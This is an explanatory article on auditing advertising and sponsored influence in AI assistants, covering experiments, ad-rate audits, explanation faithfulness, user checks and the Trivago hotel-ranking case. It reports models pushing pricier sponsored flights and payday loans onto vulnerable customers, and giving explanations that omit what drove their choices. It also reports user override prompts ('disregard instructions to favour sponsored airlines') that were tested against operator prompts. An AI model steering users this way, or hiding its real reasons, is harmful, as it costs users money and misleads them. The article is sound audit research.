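Wealth may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups also had different reasons to travel. A rich customer might be a neurosurgeon going to a concert, while a poor one had an urgent problem with a landlord or needed to care for a relative. A model might look harder for a cheap ticket in an emergency, whether the customer is rich or poor.

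A follow-up experiment varied wealth more directly by stating how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000. It also told the model that the booking site would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. The researchers then fitted this formula to the choices:

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

Here $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, $w$ is the customer's wealth, and $r$ is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient α measures how readily the model recommends sponsors in general, β how strongly the customer's extra cost as a share of their wealth affects the recommendation, and γ how strongly the commission affects it. An extra $600 is 30% of the wealth of someone with $2,000, but 0.3% for someone with $200,000.

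Most models had a moderate to high α and responded to the customer's wealth, but the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. An auditor therefore can't assume that brands gain more by paying more. If a model favours all sponsors about equally, looking for a link between spending and recommendations would miss the influence of sponsorship. Even when the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the more expensive sponsored one 21% of the time on average.

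Telling a model to put the customer first does not reliably stop it from favoring a sponsored option. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when given this instruction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time, even when told to consider only the customer's interests.

Results for one kind of product may not carry over to another. In a third experiment, the models' system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders or homework services when the user would benefit. GPT-5.1 recommended the expensive loans to people in financial trouble 71% of the time, but never promoted a homework service to someone with a maths problem the model could solve itself. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the loans, but mentioned the homework service in 25% of its answers.

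These experiments show what models do when an operator tells them to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats the experiment with twelve models and tests ways for users to escape sponsored recommendations. The experiments do not show that OpenAI, Google or any other company tells a deployed assistant to favour sponsors, but they do suggest that such an instruction would be fairly easy to detect. Without a sponsor, a model would presumably almost never choose a similar flight at twice the price, so even Claude's 28% is a large effect. An audit of a few hundred answers should detect a change of that size, provided the auditor asks about a brand that is paying at the time.

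### Ads inside the tools that agents call

Paid content can also reach a model without its maker's involvement. Agents look up flights, prices or products by calling external tools, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool's operator can put an ad or a commission-earning link among the results. The model then selects what to pass on to the user.

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, looked for such ads in November 2026. They located 101,363 tool servers that anyone could access, read the descriptions of their tools and sent test queries to the tools they could call safely. They found evidence of ads on 579 of the servers (0.57%), 226 of which returned ads in response to the queries. They also found ads in 52 of 122,656 tool packages that people install on their own computers.

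These numbers are lower bounds, since another 159,724 servers required a login. The share of servers is also a poor guide to the share of conversations that ads affect, because one popular shopping tool may receive more requests than thousands of obscure ones.

The researchers checked 6,499 of the ads for five kinds of disclosure: a sponsored label, the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship, and separation from ordinary results. Only 9.3% had a sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five. About 65% of the links also hid their destination, usually behind a redirect on the operator's own website.

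On about half of the servers that returned ads, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, mostly as affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission if the user buys something. An affiliate link does not prove that payment affected the choice of products, because the operator may have added its code to results that the tool would have returned anyway. However, commissions give the operator a reason to prefer shops that pay them.

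The ads depended on the query. When the researchers repeated a query, the two sets of ads were almost identical, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.94. Changing only the intent, for example from a general query about a product to one about buying it online, lowered the overlap by 0.40. An auditor who tests a tool only with general questions could therefore miss some of the ads that shoppers get. The labels did not improve when the user seemed ready to buy.

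Pouryousef and colleagues did not check whether the ads affected the agents' answers. An auditor could do so by giving an assistant the recorded results of a coffee-machine search in two versions, one with the paid item and one without, and comparing the recommendations. A third version with the paid item but no label would show whether the label makes a difference. In mock shops, a "Sponsored" tag made agents less likely to choose a product, but this effect may depend on whom the agent is told it works for. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma in which the effect shrank when the agent was told in its system prompt that it was working for a booking platform.

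They also propose adding a standard field for ads to MCP results. The user's software could then display the ad label even if the model left it out of the answer.

### How often ChatGPT shows ads

ChatGPT shows ads below its answers, where outsiders can count them. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación and colleagues counted them in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a sock-puppet audit from August 2026. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they used 91 simulated accounts to hold more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. That is about three ads per 100 conversations.

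*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) reports an audit of who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. Accounts associated with poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds of getting an ad by about 2%, so a difference of $50,000 would lower them by roughly 64%. The audit can't show whether advertisers, OpenAI's software or the conversations caused this pattern.

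Companies that monitor AI answers report much higher rates, mostly for commercial questions. Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026) found ads with 25.94% of 50,006 such questions submitted in the United States on 23 July 2026. Deda works for SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking ads and citations in AI answers. cloro's *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* (2026) found ads in 51.0% of American responses in the week ending 3 July. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026) reports that by September, ads appeared in 47% of conversations about video games among American desktop users.

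How often ChatGPT shows ads depends heavily on the questions asked, and the rate has also changed abruptly. Writesonic (2026), another monitoring company, saw the American rate jump from near zero to 47.7% on 26 May. In cloro's data, the overall rate fell from about 26% in late May to under 1% by mid-June, then rose again around 26 June. A single figure is therefore of little use without a date and a list of questions.

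Auditors can also use ad counts to test some of OpenAI's other promises. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that, during its test, ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. In July Deda found ads on 28.69% of healthcare questions and 28.76% of questions about news and politics. This appears to contradict the February statement, but the statement described the test phase, and many of the questions in the second category were about newspaper subscriptions, which OpenAI could argue are not political. An auditor would have to read the questions to know how many were sensitive.

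### Advertisers among the answer's sources

Deda also checked whether advertisers appeared in the answers above their ads. The answers cited the advertiser's website in only 3.63% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44%. Deda concludes that paying for an ad rarely gets a brand into the answer. That is useful to advertisers, but it doesn't show that payment has no effect.

Let $M$ be 1 if an answer names a brand and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be 1 if the brand advertises. $M(1)$ and $M(0)$ are the results for the same brand with and without advertising. The difference between advertisers and other brands is then

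$$E[M \mid A{=}1] - E[M \mid A{=}0] = \underbrace{E[M(1) - M(0) \mid A{=}1]}_{\text{effect of advertising}} + \underbrace{E[M(0) \mid A{=}1] - E[M(0) \mid A{=}0]}_{\text{difference without any advertising}}.$$

The 4.44% estimates only $E[M(1) \mid A{=}1]$. The data are equally consistent with ChatGPT naming these brands in 2% of answers without the ads, which would mean payment more than doubled their mentions, and with it naming them in 4.44%, which would mean payment had no effect.

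The last term of the equation is positive if the ad system matches ads to the conversation, because a company that sells espresso machines is then more likely to appear in both the ad and the answer. It is negative if companies buy ads mainly because ChatGPT doesn't recommend them. So even comparing advertisers with brands that don't advertise would not reveal the effect.

Many of the ads were unlikely to match the answer anyway. About 14% were no more relevant to the question than a randomly chosen ad, and at least 13.56% came from BestMoney, which is a comparison site, not a product ChatGPT might recommend. An advertiser's page could also have influenced the answer without being cited, since answers usually cite only a small share of the pages retrieved.

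A higher overlap would not prove influence either. In Google's AI Mode, the advertiser's website was among the sources in 11.53% of cases, about three times the rate in ChatGPT. But AI Mode showed ads on 50.4% of travel questions, compared with 14.96% in ChatGPT, and a large booking site may well be a source for such questions even if it doesn't advertise.

Adblock Plus's *Ads inside AI* (2026) describes tests in which the answer sometimes recommended a competitor of the company in the ad. The sponsor hadn't bought exclusive praise in those cases, but payment could still have moved it from fourth place to second, or from no mention to a brief one.

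### Comparisons that could detect an effect

To isolate the effect of payment, an auditor needs a comparison in which the payment changes and as little else as possible does. One option is to follow a brand from before it starts advertising until some weeks after, and to follow similar brands that don't advertise over the same period. The estimated effect is the change for the advertiser minus the change for the others:

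$$\hat\delta = (\bar Y_{\text{ad, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{ad, before}}) - (\bar Y_{\text{other, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{other, before}})$$

Suppose a coffee brand's share of answers rises from 30% to 38% after it begins to advertise, while the share of similar brands rises from 25% to 29%. The estimated effect of advertising is 8 − 4 = 4 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of a model update if the update affected the coffee brand and the similar brands equally.

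That assumption is easy to violate. A company often starts advertising when it launches a new product, and the launch also brings reviews, which ChatGPT may fetch. If answers have room for only a few machines and the advertiser displaces a close rival that serves as a comparison brand, the rival's loss makes the effect look bigger than it is. The best remedy is to find a brand that lets the auditor randomly choose which weeks its ads run. An auditor also needs many brands, because 10,000 answers about one brand still provide only one advertising start date. Deda's data contained 1,159 advertisers, so there are plenty of candidates.

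The second option is to compare accounts with and without ads. OpenAI lets Free users opt out of ads in return for fewer daily messages, so an auditor could open a set of Free accounts, opt out half of them at random and put the same questions to all of them. This assumes that opting out changes only the ads and the message limit. Comparing the Free plan with a paid plan would be inexpensive but less reliable, because paying customers may get other models and higher usage limits, and they probably differ from Free users.

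An auditor can also buy the ads. 404 Media, a technology news site, ran its own ads in ChatGPT and found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). An advertiser needs more than 25,000 entries to show ads only to the people on a list, but can use a shorter list to exclude people. A cooperating coffee brand could therefore recruit volunteers who use their own accounts, with real histories and memory, put a random half of them on its exclusion list and collect everyone's answers about coffee machines.

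Most volunteers eligible for the ad may never see it, which would weaken this experiment. SE Ranking ran 48 ads of its own for about two weeks, and a few of them received most of the views. If a paid ad adds 10 percentage points to a brand's share but appears in only a tenth of the relevant conversations, the difference between the groups is one point. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 30% to 31% takes about 33,000 independent answers per group, compared with 356 for a rise from 30% to 40%.

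Comparing accounts with and without ads also misses any bias towards advertisers that affects all users. If OpenAI trained its next model to favour advertisers, or fetched their pages more often for everyone, both groups would get the same biased answers. A before-and-after comparison could detect this bias, though an effect of training would appear only when the new model came out.

The third option uses the fact that ads arrive in different countries at different times. OpenAI began in the United States in February 2026, announced in March that Canada, Australia and New Zealand would follow, and by 11 August had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. If ads affect answers, brands that advertise should be recommended more often in each country when ads arrive there, but not in countries where ads have not yet launched. The test assumes that OpenAI does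 not introduce other changes, such as a new shopping feature, in the same country at the same time.

The auditor should use measured ads rather than OpenAI's announcements to date the start of advertising in each country. cloro found ads in 18.8% of Japanese responses in the week ending 3 July, more than a month before OpenAI announced the launch there. In the United States, ads officially started in February, but Writesonic saw almost none until late May.

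The sudden drop in ads in June could be especially useful for testing this. If ads influence answers, brands that were advertising should have gained mentions in late May, lost them in mid-June and gained them again at the end of the month. A model update or a wave of good reviews is unlikely to produce the same pattern. The monitoring companies may still have the answers they collected in those weeks, so the test might not require new data. They would first have to rule out that their software had failed to record the ads in June.

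Published work has mostly counted ads instead of testing their effect. As of November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of ads in deployed chatbots, by Lurie and colleagues. That audit found the ads clearly separated from the answer's text, which supports OpenAI's description of the layout. The answer itself could still be biased.

Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* compares answers over time. The marketing agency noticed unusual patterns in its clients' visibility after OpenAI announced ads on 16 January 2026, and traced the change back to 1 December. But ChatGPT did not show ads until February, so no brand was advertising there when the change began. OpenAI also changes ChatGPT often, so a change six weeks before the announcement is weak evidence that the two are connected.

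### Whether people notice advertising in answers

If readers could recognise paid content in an answer, their complaints would expose much of it without an audit. *Commercialized Generative AI* (2023) reports an early experiment in which GPT-4 and the chatbot YouChat rewrote texts to include subtle ads for well-known brands. When the brands had nothing to do with the subject, as in a text about the 2018 Turkish election, the ads were very easy to spot, even for readers who had not been told to look for them.

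Ads that fit the conversation are harder to recognise. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests from the chat history, selected a relevant product from a list and included it in the answer. They compared it with a version without ads, and also tested a version that disclosed the advertising. According to Pouryousef and colleagues' summary of the results, users often failed to recognise the ads even when the answer carried a disclosure. One researcher quoted by Adblock Plus mentions an early user study in which many people did not expect generated text to contain advertising.

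Readers are probably least likely to notice paid recommendations in shopping advice. A question about espresso machines calls for brand names, so a paid recommendation looks like any other unless the assistant discloses the payment.

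## What a user can check in a conversation

The easiest way to check a recommendation is to ask the assistant for its reasons. But a reason can be true of the recommended item without being why the assistant chose it, because nothing forces the model's explanation to match the process that produced the choice.

### How researchers test an explanation

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers record an answer and its explanation, then change one factor in the input and ask again. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation of the original answer should have included that factor.

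In an influential early test published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to reasoning problems, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

Newer reasoning models write out long working before they answer, but this working does not always reveal what influenced the answer. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads just the answer would miss most of them. Young also found that the exact rates depend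 on the classification method, with three methods giving results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same texts.

An explanation that omits a hint also isn't necessarily false, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But a shopper who wants to know whether a sponsor or an old remark affected the recommendation needs an explanation that mentions such influences.

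Models are particularly bad at acknowledging information that the user didn't type. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by giving them the same text about a user's views or expertise, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. When the text came from a tool, all 15 were less likely to write in their reasoning that they were tailoring the answer, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The questions weren't about products, but an assistant's memory may reach the model in a similar way to a tool result. Switching memory off is therefore a better check than asking the assistant, "Did you use anything you remember about me?"

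### Reasons given for a recommendation

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of AI models' explanations for their recommendations. The team, from the bank BNY, invented 100 clients, each described by 18 facts such as age, income and financial goals. Eight versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini (four of them GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning) each chose one of 13 financial advisers for every client and named the three facts that had most influenced the choice.

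The researchers then changed one fact at a time, usually to a very different value. If *y* is the adviser originally chosen and $x_{-f}$ is the client's profile with fact *f* changed, the necessity score is

$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\},$$

the share of *n* trials (normally three) in which the model *M* chose somebody else. This score can miss a factor that mattered. If an adviser suits both a client's age and their goals, changing either one may leave the choice as it was. The team therefore also calculated a sufficiency score, by hiding the other 17 facts and counting how often the model still chose the same adviser.

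In 57.6% of answers, at least one unnamed fact had a higher necessity score than the weakest of the three named facts. The figure for sufficiency was 58.1%. This test is demanding because it compares the strongest of 15 unnamed facts with the weakest of three named ones, and a model that named facts at random would fail it far more often. But the omissions were important, since changing the strongest unnamed fact led to a different adviser 69.8% of the time on average. That is almost as often as changing the fact named first (73.1%) and more often than changing those named second or third.

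More reasoning reduced one kind of omission. The share of GPT-5.4's answers that left out a fact with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting.

The models had to choose their reasons from a fixed list, and 24% of those reasons changed when the researchers repeated the question. When the models could use their own words, as ChatGPT does, about 93% changed. Many of these changes were only paraphrases, but a user who asks twice and gets a different reason still learns little about why the assistant made its choice.

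### The case for listening to explanations

An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict how 18 models would answer slightly changed questions, first without the original explanation and then with it. They measured the benefit as

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

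If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it supplies 6 of the 20 missing percentage points and scores 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also raised accuracy more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of itself contains information beyond a plausible guess.

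However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all the predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would stay on course because it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians, it swerved.

The best evidence on consumer choices comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on examples of choices between products such as condos or refrigerators. The choices followed random weights on attributes such as ceiling height, and the training examples never stated those weights. When the models then reported their weights, the reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were using, and further training on accurate reports raised this to about 0.75. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, but the original models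 scored close to zero before this training, so common sense can't explain the result. OpenAI could in principle train ChatGPT to describe its criteria more accurately, although the study used specially trained models and choices with five attributes.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that participants predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions more accurately after reading its explanation of the original answer.

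A user can therefore test the explanation as a prediction. The most useful follow-up is "what would have to change for you to recommend a different machine?", because the user can then make that change in a new chat and see whether the recommendation changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing changes that altered their answers, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

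Repeating a prompt once is rarely enough. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In its clearest example, a model misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after two parameters were renamed. An effect that large would usually be visible in a single pair of answers, but a user could easily confuse a weaker one with the ordinary variation between answers.

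### Opening the cited pages

The sources an assistant displays let the user check its claims against something outside the model. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared 98,020 claims in Google's AI-written answers with the pages those answers cited. The pages supported 89% of the claims. In 7.0% of cases no cited page mentioned the claim, in 2.7% a page contradicted it, and in 1.4% the pages disagreed with each other. The failure rate may be overstated because the software didn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have, the rate would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Excluding searches for trending products, the pages supported 85.9% of shopping claims, but the whole shopping category had only 23 AI Overviews.

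Other studies report much lower support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that the cited text supported only 47.1% of directly cited statements in medical AI Overviews, compared with 94.8% for health in Xu and colleagues' study. Part of the gap is probably because Xu and colleagues checked each claim against every page the answer cited, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it didn't support it. The medical study also used different questions and a different automated checker. For chatbots, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support even with web search.

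A cited page may support the text yet have played no part in the recommendation, because the model can add the citation afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation and reports that up to 57% of citations in its experiment were unfaithful.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to find out how this can happen. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other to see which parts controlled whether it added a citation. The decision relied heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, and it could run alongside the process that produced the answer. Larger commercial models may work differently, but their users have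 no way to tell from the finished text.

A user can use the browser's search function to look for the recommended product's name on each cited page. If the name appears on none of them, the recommendation must have come from somewhere else, such as the model's training, a merchant's product data or a page that the answer didn't cite. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) calls such a name an "unmatched exposure".

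### Asking for a table

A user can also try to improve the recommendation without finding out what shaped it. In May 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*, a paper from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, repeated the experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a booking site's system prompt instructed models to favour sponsored flights that cost about twice as much. The paper tested ten open models (models with downloadable weights), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model.

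The main result held up. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten did so more often for customers who seemed wealthy. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80. The payday-loan result was stronger than before, with both OpenAI models promoting the lenders to people in financial trouble in all 200 trials and the open models doing so in 958 of 1,000.

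The absolute rates are less certain than they look, because another language model judged which flight each answer recommended. The open models' average was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three judges scored the same answers. In the first attempt the rate was only 4.7%, because the judge's token limit was so low that it ran out while reasoning, before giving a verdict.

The researchers then added one of four short requests to the customer's message. The table gives the share of trials in which the model still recommended the sponsored flight.

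| Customer's added request | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 61% | 45% |
| Drop the booking-site role and be my independent adviser | 20.1% | 27% | 6% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 0% | 3% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 0% | 13% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

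Asking for a table cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in the two OpenAI models, though zero in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The open models' rate stayed below 2% with all three judges. Asking the model to play an independent adviser was much less reliable and had no effect on one of Google's small Gemma models.

When the operator's system prompt told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, the rate fell from 45% to 26%, compared with zero when the customer asked for a table.

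It is unclear how much the table helped. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and in the open models this rule alone produced most of the reduction. For GPT-4o, adding the table reduced the rate from 13% to zero, so the table may help a model apply the rule. The researchers didn't test a table without the rule. Someone who would pay more for a better espresso machine would have to state a different rule, such as picking the best-rated machine under 300 euros.

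The table request protects users because it replaces the operator's criterion with theirs, but for the same reason it doesn't reveal the operator's criterion. GPT-4o recommended the cheaper flight every time it received this request, despite the instruction to favour sponsors, and it would presumably do the same without that instruction. The plain question reveals more, because GPT-4o then recommended a flight at twice the price in 45% of trials, which would be very odd without a sponsor. Asking the plain question several times is therefore a better way to investigate the operator, though the table request is better for finding a cheap flight.

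The table also contains only the options the assistant puts in it. In the experiment, both flights were already in the prompt, but when someone asks a real shopping question, ChatGPT chooses the options. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) asked the model Llama-70B for three lists of 20 plausible products per request. For 42.9% of headphone requests, the first 40 different products it named included none that Reddit users had mentioned in reply to the same request. Even a neutral table would lead to a poor choice if all its options were poor. The researchers who tested the table request on flights also didn't try it on the payday loans, and someone desperate for money may not think to ask for a table.

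### What other checks can expose

Users can most conclusively check whether a product meets their own firm requirements, such as a price limit. Even this can be laborious, because products come in many versions. Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 car recommendations against requests for a particular drivetrain or transmission and could settle only 390. The car met the requirement in 356 of those and clearly didn't in 34.

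Asking the same question in several new chats shows how much the recommendation depends on chance. If the same product comes first in five out of five chats, the assistant probably ranks it first at least 55% of the time, since a lower rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. But a stable recommendation can still be biased, because a system prompt that favours one brand applies in every new chat.

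A user who has narrowed the choice to two or three options can check whether their order affects the recommendation. The user pastes them into a new chat, asks for the best one, then repeats the question with the order reversed. Hallak and colleagues did this with pairs of cars. The small model Llama-8B chose whichever car came first in both orders in 25.6% of trials, which means it had no real preference between the two cars in those trials. The other five models kept their original recommendation in both orders in 78.5% to 85.8% of trials, which shows that they were fairly consistent but not that their advice was good.

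If the recommendation is repeatedly different from the original when memory is off, as in a temporary chat, personal information probably affected the original. The system prompt stays in place, so this check can't detect a preference that the operator applies to everyone.

A second assistant from another company doesn't have the shop's instructions, so it is a good check on the shop's own chatbot. It works best if the user asks it to compare the same two machines without revealing which one the first assistant recommended. If the assistants disagree, that is weak evidence of bias, since assistants often name different products anyway. They may also agree on a bad machine because both models learned from the same reviews.

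### One conversation, checked

Suppose our user in Spain asks ChatGPT for an espresso machine under 300 euros. It recommends machine A because it is "easy to clean and ideal for a small kitchen". The user hasn't mentioned a kitchen in this chat, but complained about a tiny one months ago. The results below are invented.

| What the user does | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the price | 289 euros with delivery | A meets the price limit |
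| Opens the cited pages | They call A easy to clean but don't mention kitchens | The kitchen came from elsewhere, probably memory |
| Asks the plain question in ten temporary chats | A comes first in 2 | Without personal information, A is not the usual choice |
| Adds "my kitchen is small" in ten more | A comes first in 8 | Kitchen size matters a great deal |
| Also adds "I don't mind cleaning" in ten more | A comes first in 8 | Ease of cleaning may not have mattered much |
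| Asks a second assistant to compare A with machine B, in both orders | It chooses B both times | B is worth considering |

If kitchen size made no difference, a gap as large as 2 against 8, with ten chats each, would occur only about 2% of the time. A gap as large as 1 against 4, with five chats each, would occur about 21% of the time, so the user could conclude very little from it. The finding on cleaning is also weak, because the margin of error with ten chats on each side is about 35 percentage points.

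The user now knows that one stated reason probably affected the choice and that the other is true of the machine but had no visible effect. If the small kitchen belonged to a flat they have since left, they should delete that memory and ask again. They still can't tell whether A's manufacturer has a commercial arrangement with OpenAI, because it could have affected all 30 temporary chats equally. The test also takes more chats than most people would run to choose an espresso machine.

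### What an interface could show

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the assistant displayed its criteria next to the recommendation. Hallak and colleagues' framework for diagnosing bad advice would make a good template. It separates the facts in the request from the model's own assumptions, firm requirements from preferences, and the full list of candidates from those that remain after filtering. For our user, the display might read:

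> You asked for an espresso machine under 300 euros. We assumed your kitchen is small, based on a chat in March (remove). We considered 14 machines. We excluded 6 that cost too much, 2 that were out of stock and 3 that were wider than 25 cm. From the remaining 3, we chose machine A.

The user can see immediately that they never asked for a machine narrower than 25 cm. Hallak and colleagues describe the same kind of error with cars, where a model turns "SUV or minivan" into "SUV only". If the assistant doesn't display its criteria, the user has no sign that it has ruled out half the suitable options.

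How the assistant produces the display matters more than how it looks. If ordinary software applies the filters, it can record which machines it removed and why. If the language model writes the list afterwards, the list can be as unfaithful as any other explanation. Having the model write the list first doesn't solve the problem. Hallak and colleagues warn that asking for structured output may change the recommendation. When they gave Llama-70B a ready-made list of facts from 400 car requests, its agreement with products named in Reddit replies didn't improve (22.9% without the list, 22.0% with it), and the model could rewrite the list. A "remove" button should therefore come with a test of whether removing an assumption changes the recommendation.

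There is more evidence that people respond to explanations than that they check them. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written explanations based on recipes' nutritional values influenced choices as effectively as traffic-light labels. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites research finding that even explanations that are not factual can persuade people to accept recommendations. A randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, so many people evidently stop at the summary.

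The same could happen to a display of filters, or it might reassure shoppers who don't read it. A company could test this by adding a wrong filter, such as the 25 cm limit, for a random group of volunteers and counting how many remove it before they buy.

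## Checking the company's own records

Shoppers and outside researchers who collect an assistant's answers can't see whether a commission affected its choice of an espresso machine. The company is better placed to find out because it has the contracts and can record everything the assistant received before answering. An Australian case about hotel prices, from before ChatGPT, shows how much such records can prove.

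### Trivago and the best price

Trivago is a price-comparison site for hotels. Its Australian television advertisements promised that users would find their "ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the site gathered prices from booking sites such as Expedia and displayed one price in large green type. The booking sites paid Trivago a fee for every click on their offers and competed by bidding higher fees.

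The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Trivago in 2018. Experts for both sides received descriptions of Trivago's algorithm and the offers for three dates in four cities. The algorithm scored each offer using the hotel price, the fee and several other inputs, and put the highest-scoring offer in the top position. The Federal Court of Australia noted in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) that the experts agreed a more expensive offer had taken the top position over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings.

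In about 30% of listings, the top offer was more expensive than the cheapest one by no more than 1%, and in 11.3% it was more expensive by over 10%. When the top offer wasn't the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest one in 95.9% of cases.

The experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered overall. Victor Bajanov, the ACCC's expert, trained a statistical model to predict which offers had won. David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist and Trivago's expert, changed the inputs to the algorithm and observed how the winners changed.

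| Relative importance | Bajanov: explaining the actual winners | Parkes: changing the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Hotel price | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |

Parkes explained the gap with the example of flats in one neighbourhood. Landlords who ask too much find no tenants, so rents end up close together, and differences in daylight seem to determine which flat people take, even though rent still matters. Similarly, booking sites needed competitive prices to have any chance of being chosen, and the fee then often determined which one was.

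The judge found that both methods were valid but answered different questions, and didn't choose between them. Even by Parkes's figures, the fee was the second most important factor. Trivago also hid offers whose fees were below a minimum, so the cheapest offer sometimes never appeared. The judge held that this alone made the claim about the best price misleading, whichever expert was right.

Trivago appealed, partly on the grounds that it had disclosed the payments. A note that appeared when users hovered over a button listed "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites" after several other factors. In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia's appeal judges were not persuaded, because the note left unclear who received the compensation and how much it affected the ranking. The case concerns Australian consumer law,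 but it should worry any company that puts an important commercial factor at the end of a long list.

In 2022 the judge ordered Trivago to pay 44.7 million Australian dollars. The ACCC had asked for at least 90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than 15 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022) sets out what the company's records showed for the whole period from December 2016 to September 2019:

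- Users clicked about 57 million times on top offers that were not the cheapest, which was 54% of all clicks on top offers.
- Trivago earned 53 to 58 million dollars more from these clicks than it would have earned if the users had clicked on the cheapest offers.
- Consumers paid an estimated 37 million dollars more for their rooms, or about 30 million after cancellations.

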